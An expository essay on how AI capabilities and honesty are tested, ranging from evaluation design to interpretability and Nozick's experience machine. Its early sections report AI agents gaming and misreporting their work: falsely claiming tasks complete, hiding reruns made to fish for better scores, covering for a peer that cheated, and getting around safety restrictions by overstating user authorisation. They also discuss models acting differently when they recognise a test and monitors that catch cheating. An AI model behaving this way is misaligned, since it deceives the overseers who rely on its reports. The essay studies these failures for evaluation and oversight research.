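The reading result applies mainly to people who skim, because a 5,000-token passage has about 3,750 words, too many to read properly in three minutes. But people who vote on chatbot answers may spend even less time on them. The programming result rests on ten students and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and rewarding a model for passing two simple tests is likely to produce programs that pass only simple tests. We can't tell from the experiment how often a current model misleads its users, but it does show that ordinary training on approval can make people worse judges even when nobody planned it.

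### Greenblatt's account

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, described similar behaviour in commercial models. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he writes that they oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished.

Greenblatt, for example, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between jobs instead of waiting for each to finish, and to let users interrupt the program. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The model also left out the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the model presented all this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually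 done the conversion, it said it had not.

A model ran a script to set up some new machines. The script reported errors, but the model said the job was done.

Greenblatt tried several remedies. He gave the agent a checklist, and then a program that kept it from stopping until it typed that the checklist was complete. The agent sometimes typed this when it wasn't true. It also cited time limits that did not exist.

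Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but reviewers often believed the first copy's write-up. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's verdict could be a poor measure of progress. In one case, Greenblatt had several agents try to raise a score in parallel, then asked another agent to compare and merge their methods. That agent did not mention that one of the others had blatantly cheated, though it said so immediately when he asked.

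Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency across many kinds of task to make work appear successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. He thinks it comes from a mix of habits that training rewarded, not from a plan, and that the main cause is probably how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

The account rests mainly on his own use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He tends to give them very difficult projects and let them run unsupervised for a long time, and he expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He gives few numbers, but he estimates that Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on certain kinds of task. He also admits that some failures may be innocent mistakes that a more capable model would not make.

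Greenblatt expected the problem to shrink. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year it would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer a main obstacle to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for work that is as hard for future models as his was for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist in work that is extremely hard to check, where experts disagree and no program can test the result.

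### What later models do

Eight months later, the plainest form of the problem had become much less common, at least in developers' own tests. In one test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reported by Digital Applied (2026), models had to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, but Opus 4.8 did so 3.7% of the time, Fable 5 4.6% and Mythos 5 6.0%. Mythos 5 was also more likely to call a real bug a "design decision" than to report it.

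In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. The company also found cases in which the model got around safety restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few similar incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

Two criticisms of system cards give reason for caution about these results. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much worse in his own work than their system cards had led him to expect. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises that card's thoroughness but argues that the card is sometimes more reassuring than its evidence supports.

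Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses Mythos 5.2 as its main example. Anthropic's automated review found that in 43% of the model's test conversations, it internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changes or in which direction, so nobody can simply correct the scores for it.

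An outside test on a harder task is less encouraging. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training.

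The two models repeated nearly identical training runs when they made little progress. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so repeating a useless method and keeping the best score will look like an improvement. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own repeats out of its write-up entirely.

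Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. Newer models did something similar. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. It searched the code for the method's name but never mentioned the method in its write-up.

Owen and Bye note that the two original write-ups contained no direct untruths. This helps explain how the same model, Fable 5, could be honest about failed tests over 95% of the time and still mislead Epoch's researchers. A grader can easily check whether a summary reports a failed test, but has to know the project well to notice when a write-up gives too little prominence to repeated runs or earlier work. So far, this fits Greenblatt's forecast that the easily noticed failures would shrink first, though Epoch's evidence comes from only one task.

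### Habit, aim or lack of ability

This behaviour has at least three possible explanations. Training may have left the model with habits that earned good grades, such as writing in a confident tone or skipping the parts most likely to go wrong. The model may instead pursue the appearance of success more flexibly, looking for whatever will work in a given situation. Or it may be unable to do the work, or to notice that it has not done it.

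Lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. Fable 5's note about fishing for better checkpoints shows that it knew what the reruns were for. The quick admissions Greenblatt received are weaker evidence, because asking "did you finish everything?" prompts the model to check again, and it may discover the gap only then.

But lack of ability does explain a good deal. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study of two agents working on research projects. When criticized, the agents added caveats to their findings and kept to unpromising lines of research. Adding caveats looks like an attempt to please a reviewer, but the agents also ignored explicit limits on the length of their papers, which was unlikely to please one.

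In the same study, according to R&D World, one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use. Poor planning would explain both outcomes.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes similar trouble with earlier agents, which failed to complete three of four attempts to produce a research paper. Recurring problems included departing from the planned method and losing earlier information in long tasks. An agent that has lost track of part of its instructions can report unfinished work as finished without deliberately hiding anything.

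Some of the evidence that models pursue success more flexibly comes from training itself. Digital Applied reports that in coding exercises that were easy to cheat on, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden signs that the model was treating the work as graded, and 6% involved active exploitation. One reader of Greenblatt's essay objected that he was playing the problem down, arguing that everything Greenblatt described could come from models doing their best to get whatever training would have rewarded.

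In their 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the model Wen's team had trained. Output that misleads people as a side effect of training may therefore arise differently from planned sabotage inside a model, though the detector could also have failed for some other reason.

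Habits learned in training seem to best explain most of the overselling, and lack of ability seems to explain many of the unfinished tasks. Owen and Bye leave open whether their models cheated, were confused or behaved incoherently, and one model could well do all three in a single project.

A false report does the same damage to someone who relies on it whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Making models more capable should fix failures that come from a lack of ability, and better grading should weaken bad habits. If a model actually pursues the appearance of success, though, better grading could also teach it to hide its failures more carefully.

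### Failures that a benchmark can measure

When graders can measure a failure reliably, training can reduce it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for training methods to reduce such failures. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

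An agent would propose a training method and apply it to the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, counted as one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark does not improve, so an agent could not win by exploiting the quirks of a single benchmark.

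The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The agents' best method also outperformed the methods suggested by 28 experienced researchers on each of the seven failures those suggestions covered.

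Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The comparison mainly shows that trying many ideas is cheap when a program can score them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

The methods that reduced deception may also have made the model worse in other ways. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged its general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, so it isn't clear that the methods made the model better for its users.

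Some of the agents cheated too. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, as in Epoch's experiment. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was the method the researchers reported. The agents had few ways to cheat because they never saw the test questions and a second model read their code before each run.

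Safeguards like these are much harder to build for work that no benchmark can score. *TASTE* found that even experienced researchers often disagree about which research proposals are good. A grader judging such work may well accept most of the polished failures, and training then strengthens the wrong habit, as in the example of the two ways of summarising.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could lead people to believe that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. One reason is that the agents, as the paper points out, share training methods and data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 30% of the time, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

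Human supervision does not fully solve this. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three such projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened.

Training on a grader's verdicts can also make the remaining failures harder to find. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs have a flaw the grader can detect and another 10% have one it can't. If training removes nine tenths of the visible flaws and none of the hidden ones, the failure rate the grader measures falls from 10% to 1%, while the true rate falls only from 20% to 11%. Ten of every eleven remaining failures are then hidden from the grader.

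## Tests that tell ability from resemblance

A grader who asks only one kind of question will repeatedly miss the same flaws. Many of the questions used to grade language models come from exams written for people, and a high mark on such an exam can be weaker evidence of ability for a model than for a student.

### Why exams made for people can mislead

An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject, but teachers trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that such questions are a valid test of a language model only if models make the same kinds of mistakes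 as people.

Their formal version starts with all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus. An interpretation f marks each text x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who marks every text in the keystone set S correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches the correct one, f*, on every text in S but differs from it on some other text. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

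Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways: some expect five, eight and five syllables, and others accept any poem of three lines. A single poem with five, eight and five syllables is then a keystone set, because both groups would wrongly accept it. A model could pass this test by rejecting the poem and still lack the concept, because it could miscount the syllables in unusual words, a mistake that nobody in the example makes.

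Exams written for people are reliable tests of models if models misunderstand things only in ways that people do. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that, even without this assumption, a model that scores 95% on a sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions of the same kind. But anything else people infer from the score is then in doubt.

### Defining a concept and using it

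Mancoridis and colleagues open their paper with an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, though it recognised this when asked whether they did. The researchers argue that no human misunderstanding would produce this combination of answers.

The researchers used two procedures to measure how common such cases are. For the first, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether a model that had defined a concept could also use it, by asking it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, or edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

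The published "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. A model that guesses yes or no at random is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the judging error rate to make guessing score 1. The models therefore misjudged about 28% of the examples. According to the caption of the results table, only the judging rates are doubled, so the models failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

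These are high error rates for concepts the models could define. But a definition is a weak keystone, because students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one might doubt a student's grasp of the quadratic formula until the student had used it a few times, so they repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone that also required several correct judgements. They found only a modest improvement. But their standard for success was severe, because a model had to get ten further questions right. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right, with independent errors, would meet that standard only 35% of the time.

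A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. That may be true of the rhymes, but it is less obvious for the psychological biases, where hired behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Without a human error rate, the 28% and 40% show that the models were unreliable, but not that they misunderstood in ways people never do.

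The second procedure needs no human grader. After answering a benchmark question correctly, a model writes five related questions, answers them and marks its own answers. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had each model write a slightly wrong answer and mark that. The verdict was the opposite of what it should have been about 31% of the time, a rate the paper again doubles, to 0.62.

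*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives an example about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but did not mark that answer as correct when it checked its own work. The researchers count such cases because a model that understood cousins would have recognized that the answer was right.

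They call the result a lower bound because the test misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. It is a lower bound on how often the model makes a mistake somewhere in the procedure, but not clearly on how often it misunderstands, because a person who understands cousins can also slip when working through a family tree.

The researchers also asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to classify what they had written. Across nine models, the classification contradicted the original answer about 11% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, contradicted itself in fewer than 2% of cases, and GPT-4o in 32%. Yet GPT-4o did better than o3-mini at marking its own answers in the second procedure. A model can evidently be consistent about its own examples and still unreliable on related questions, so neither figure is a general measure of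 understanding.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates no longer describe the models people use. Similar gaps still appear in work from late 2026, though their size varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use that information to answer further questions. In the most extreme case, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5% of the time. On another benchmark the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model applied mental states better than it recognised them.

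### Changing the question

A tester can also alter a question and see whether the answer changes as it should. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an experiment in which Erik Arakelyan's team asked six models whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, beads of perspiration on a man's brow imply that sweat has built up on his face. The researchers then reworded the second sentence without changing its meaning, so the answer should have stayed the same. On sentences from outside their training data, the models changed up to 58% of their decisions.

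Some of those changes would happen with any imperfect model. The researchers reworded only sentences that a model had judged correctly, and some of those judgements were presumably lucky guesses that the model would often fail to repeat. But luck is a poor explanation for a figure as high as 58%.

Other changes remove the information that a question depends on. The Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of common sense, asks what "it" refers to in sentences such as one about a tree that has crashed through a roof. "It" is the roof if the speaker needs to get it repaired, and the tree if the speaker needs to get it removed. Ananya reports that Yanai Elazar and colleagues made the sentences nonsensical and gave them to a model called RoBERTa, which still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Roofs and repairs often appear together in text, so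 the model could do better than guessing without working out what had happened. The chest X-ray benchmark had the same weakness, since a model passed it without X-rays.

One test changes a task's premises so that the answer changes too. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, the same numerals add up to 100 because both columns produce a carry. A model that has learned the general method of addition should manage both, while one that relies on familiar sums will do much worse in base 9. GPT-4 did far better in base 10, though it beat chance in both.

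People also do worse at sums in base 9 than in base 10, so a drop in a model's score does not by itself prove that it had only memorised sums. The tester has to compare the drop with that of people who know the rule, and should check separately that the model can count in base 9.

Recent models still have trouble with some altered premises. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems set in worlds with changed physical laws. Each model had five trials, which is too few to rank the models. Seven of the 15 trials passed the first stage, and none passed every stage. In half of the first-stage failures, the model did not treat the new law as universal. A model could describe the law's effects in each area of physics separately and still fail. In 23 of 60 graded cases, the model got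 the direction of a change right but the ratio wrong, which suggests that the models took in the new premise but did not fully work out its consequences.

A test can penalise a sensible reading if its questions are badly altered. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject falsified definitions. For example, one definition said that a standby component takes over after a failure "in a primary element", and the falsified version left those words out. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model noticed the problem in its working and then dismissed it. Accepting a falsified definition is a fault if the job is to check definitions word for word. But a programmer who read the standby definition might also fill in the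 missing words, and the researchers acknowledge that people would find some of the changes hard to spot.

Changing surface details, such as the names or the setting, carries less of this risk because the original method still works. Changing the numbers also helps against memorised benchmark answers, since a model that has seen the answer to one version can't get another right by repeating it.

### What a model carries over to a new task

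Further training on a related task gives a different kind of evidence. A model that has learned the principle behind one task should need only a few examples to learn another that depends on the same principle. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried this with planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

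F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits from our own solar system. Its force predictions for the other points were poor.

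In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used software to search for the formula that best described the network's force predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

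So the network had not learned a general law of gravity that it could readily use elsewhere. Its original training did not require one. The researchers left out the pull of the planets on one another, so a method that continues ellipses would answer every training question. The network's failure to predict forces does not count against it as a predictor of positions.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They trained the networks further on tasks that depend only on the board. A network that keeps track of the board should then give the same answer for two games that have reached the same position, and usually different answers for different positions. They scored each tendency from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored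 0.70 for the first and 0.62 for the second. An identical network without the initial training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so that training had not improved either score.

The trained networks carried over only part of the information about the board. When the researchers trained one of them to draw the position, it often drew a wrong one that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Those errors are harmless to someone who wants legal moves, but not to someone who wants to know which side has more pieces. Networks that scored better on the two measures generally learned such new tasks better.

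### Looking inside the model

A model's behaviour doesn't settle which method it used to produce an answer, and its own account of the method is of limited help. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) illustrates this with how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. If the first path puts the sum in the nineties and the second finds that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95.

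When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from human-written explanations but had to find its own way to add. A pupil could safely learn from Claude's explanation, because it describes a valid way to add the numbers. But it is a false account of what the model did, and it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's mistakes.

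In other cases, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that would lead to it. But when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers traced a step that calculated the square root of 64, as the written working implied.

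Researchers can also change something inside a model and watch the effect, which is stronger evidence than reading its contents. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first represented that Dallas is in Texas, then combined this with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that the model was using the intermediate step. In the small chess networks discussed earlier, by contrast, a probe could read a board that seemed to play little part in choosing their moves.

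Anthropic says that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. In 2025, a researcher needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Failing to find a trace of the cosine calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding a trace and altering it.

Much smaller networks can be explained completely. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a network to add whole numbers and verified its entire method, including how it handles rare cases that training tends to neglect. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* describes how analyzing another small network revealed a rare kind of sum that the network got wrong and the cause of the error.

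Random testing can easily miss such sums. In 44,445 + 55,555, the carry from the ones column passes through the other four columns. For two random five-digit numbers (allowing zeros at the front), the chance of this is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about one in 22,000. A tester who tried 1,000 random sums would probably not see one, but someone who knew how the network handled carries could choose one deliberately.

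### The same predictions from different methods

Two networks can give nearly the same answers but be organised quite differently. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Kepler to Newton* when they investigated why the network in the orbit study had not learned about forces.

Part of the reason was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It never learned this well, and therefore could not reliably work out the distances needed to calculate gravity.

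Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the problem and gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small errors to the positions during training, so the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. The networks then predicted orbits well, but whether they represented forces depended on how many past positions they were given.

With 100 past positions, a network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the force was encoded almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are all that Newton's method needs. If r₀ is the planet's previous position, r₁ its current one and Δt the short time between them, the next position is approximately

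r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ − GM r₁ (Δt)² / |r₁|³,

where M is the mass of the sun, which sits at the origin. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun.

So ordinary networks can learn to represent forces, though the orbit study may seem to suggest otherwise. But the network that saw more past points predicted more accurately far ahead, because fitting an ellipse to many points evens out small errors. It would have scored higher on a benchmark of orbit predictions than the network that represented forces.

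The two methods should differ on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a collision knocks a planet into a new orbit. A network that works from forces and the last two positions should predict correctly again once it has two positions from after the collision. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions will mix points from two orbits, and should go wrong until all 100 come from the new one. Liu and colleagues also speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations outside its training. But it would still go wrong if the sun were heavier, because all the training orbits had a sun of the same mass and the network cannot work out a new mass from two positions.

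*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two internal representations can agree on all the observed data but disagree once someone intervenes in the process that produced it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that ordinary training tends to produce several separate mechanisms where one reusable concept would do. If so, a model could apply a rule correctly in one setting and incorrectly in another, because a different mechanism handles each. This remains a hypothesis. Claude uses the same internal concepts for "small" and "opposite" in English, French and Chinese, which is evidence that large models do reuse some concepts.

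### One success and one failure

A single success or failure can mislead a tester about whether a model has an ability. In each task of *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, the model must infer a rule and apply it to ten test queries. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, solved at least one query in 93.21% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.17%. In about 70% of the tasks, it solved some queries but not others, so a tester who tried only one could have concluded either that it had the ability or that it lacked it, depending on the query.

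The inverted chess game discussed at the beginning shows how one failure can lead someone to deny an ability. When OpenAI's o1 missed the trick, the economist Gary Smith took this as a sign that language models respond badly to anything unlike their training data. A commenter on *Retroactively Validated Hype* reported that a later reasoning model, version 5.2, identified the trick at once. Another tried Gemini 3, whose fast version failed but whose slower reasoning version identified its mistake when asked to repeat the exercise. These later successes are not clear evidence of ability either, because the puzzle and its solution were on the internet by then and a model might have had access to them.

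Linguists distinguish what a speaker knows about a language (competence) from what the speaker does on a particular occasion (performance). A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, because a machine can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For instance, some Claude models failed chess puzzles because they reached a text limit before submitting a move.

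*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) applies the distinction to questions about what characters believe. A model can fail such a question because the rules of the imaginary world are unclear, even if it could reason about beliefs once it knew what had happened. The researchers therefore separated errors in following events from errors in reasoning about them. In one reasoning error, a model correctly recorded that Karen had opened a microwave, seen some chips and left them there, but it concluded that she was looking for chips, even though leaving them suggests she was not.

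A model's defenders could misuse the distinction to blame any failure on the circumstances. To test this explanation, they have to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds. The Llama model that recognised mental states but did not apply them may have faced such an obstacle, because step-by-step prompts and worked examples closed part of gaps like this one. But worked examples may also teach the model what it was missing, so improvement after only an instruction to think in steps is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

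An ability that does not show up in normal use has little value to a user until someone finds a way to bring it out. If a model writes discharge letters that leave out drugs, the hospital gains nothing from knowing that the model could have listed them all. That knowledge is useful to whoever writes the model's instructions, because better instructions might fix the problem with little effort.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of bias towards human standards: overlooking obstacles of this sort, and denying that a model is competent because its method differs from ours. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 is one such method. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a stranger one. It reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposes that they add two numbers by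 rotating the helix. People aren't taught to add this way, but it is still addition if it gives the right sums.

An unfamiliar method is a reason for doubt only if we can say which cases it will get wrong. Chess players accepted long ago that engines examine positions in a way no human could, and nobody thinks an engine's winning move is fake. There is reason to doubt a system that uses word associations to pass the Winograd test, because they give the wrong answer whenever the less usual reading is correct. Block's imaginary table of conversations has no gaps within its one-hour limit, so its critics need an objection other than unreliability.

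### What each kind of test can establish

An ordinary benchmark can show how often a model succeeds on questions like the ones it contains. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its error rate on such questions is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would answer all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time. That estimate does not apply to other kinds of question, or when an adversary chooses questions to make the model fail, as the chess opponent that searched for illegal replies did.

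Testers can learn what an answer depends on by altering the question. In the test described earlier, which reversed an essay's conclusion, a single unchanged summary proves that the summary did not depend on that conclusion. Passing the test, however, rules out only the shortcut the tester had in mind. A model could respond properly to a reversed conclusion and still ignore a changed dose or date.

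Further training can show whether a model has learned something it readily applies to related tasks. This matters most to developers who plan to adapt the model or scientists who hope it has discovered a law. It matters much less to an astronomer who needs only next month's positions in the sky and can check past predictions against observations.

Researchers can identify the method a network uses by looking inside it, though the strength of the evidence depends on how they look. Reading a quantity from the network's activity shows that the information is there. Changing that quantity and seeing the answer change shows that the network uses it. Removing a whole part, as in the ablation of Queen's chess network, shows how much the system relied on that part. Only a complete account of the method can guarantee that the network will answer correctly in untried cases. Researchers have such accounts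 for small networks that do addition, but not for the models people talk to.

Most users cannot look inside a model or train it further, but they can change the input. Someone who plans to rely on an assistant to summarise contracts could take a contract they know well, change the notice period in one clause, add an exception to another, and check whether the new summary includes both changes.

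## Tasks valued for who does them and how

An assistant could pass every such test and still be the wrong choice for the work. Even if everyone knows that an essay, a chess game or a letter of condolence is flawless, people may still care who produced it. This is usually because doing the task teaches whoever does it, because the result is evidence about that person, or because the task is part of a relationship. Some philosophers also hold that doing things oneself is good in itself.

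### Nozick's machines

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines scientists who can stimulate a person's brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library. Once inside, they believe the experiences are real. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

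Nozick expects people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone in the machine's tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. And the machine would confine them to a world that people had made up.

Nozick also briefly mentions a "result machine", which is closer to AI. It produces any result in the world that its user would have produced, so the novel exists and other people can read it. He still finds such machines disturbing, because they would live our lives for us. He does not work out exactly what would be missing, but suggests that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

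People might refuse the experience machine because they prefer the life they already have. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by telling participants they were already in the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, and half did when told they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people valued contact with reality as much as Nozick supposes, more of them should have chosen reality when it came with a fortune.

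De Brigard's most quoted figure is weaker evidence. Only 13% wanted to leave the machine when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, but the prison is a good enough reason to stay, and the figure comes from just 24 people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites the 13% as a sign of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are, without mentioning the prison.

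Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried more carefully to remove the bias. Of 79 students who read Nozick's version, 84% chose reality. Another 77 judged what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, and 55% chose the machine. With so few people, that result is compatible with an even split. Weijers concludes that his version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, restates the objection and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

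Some philosophers now compare a real life with one in the machine that feels exactly the same, so that nobody has to give anything up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which more than 90% of people chose the real life for a stranger, but they could not answer that the two lives were equally good. The choice is also weak evidence of how much reality matters. Someone who is 99% sure that only experiences count should still pick the real life, since they would lose nothing and it might be better.

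These experiments weaken the inference from what people prefer to what is valuable, but they don't show that experience is all that matters. Nozick's later example of a deceived man is harder to explain as a preference for the familiar. The man is proud of his art and happy with his family. He never finds out that his friends and critics only pretend to admire his work, that his partner is unfaithful and that his children detest him. Few people would want such a life for their own children, however pleasant it felt.

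### Perfect forgeries

Unlike the novel in the experience machine, a forged painting exists, and people can enjoy it for years. In 1937 a museum in Rotterdam unveiled a painting that a leading expert called "every inch a Vermeer". Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom the critics had dismissed, had made it with badger-hair brushes and pigment he crushed himself. Dutton recounts in *Artistic Crimes* that the forgery came to light after the Second World War, when van Meegeren stood trial for selling a national treasure to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. In his defence, he confessed that he had painted it and others himself, though some critics refused to believe him.

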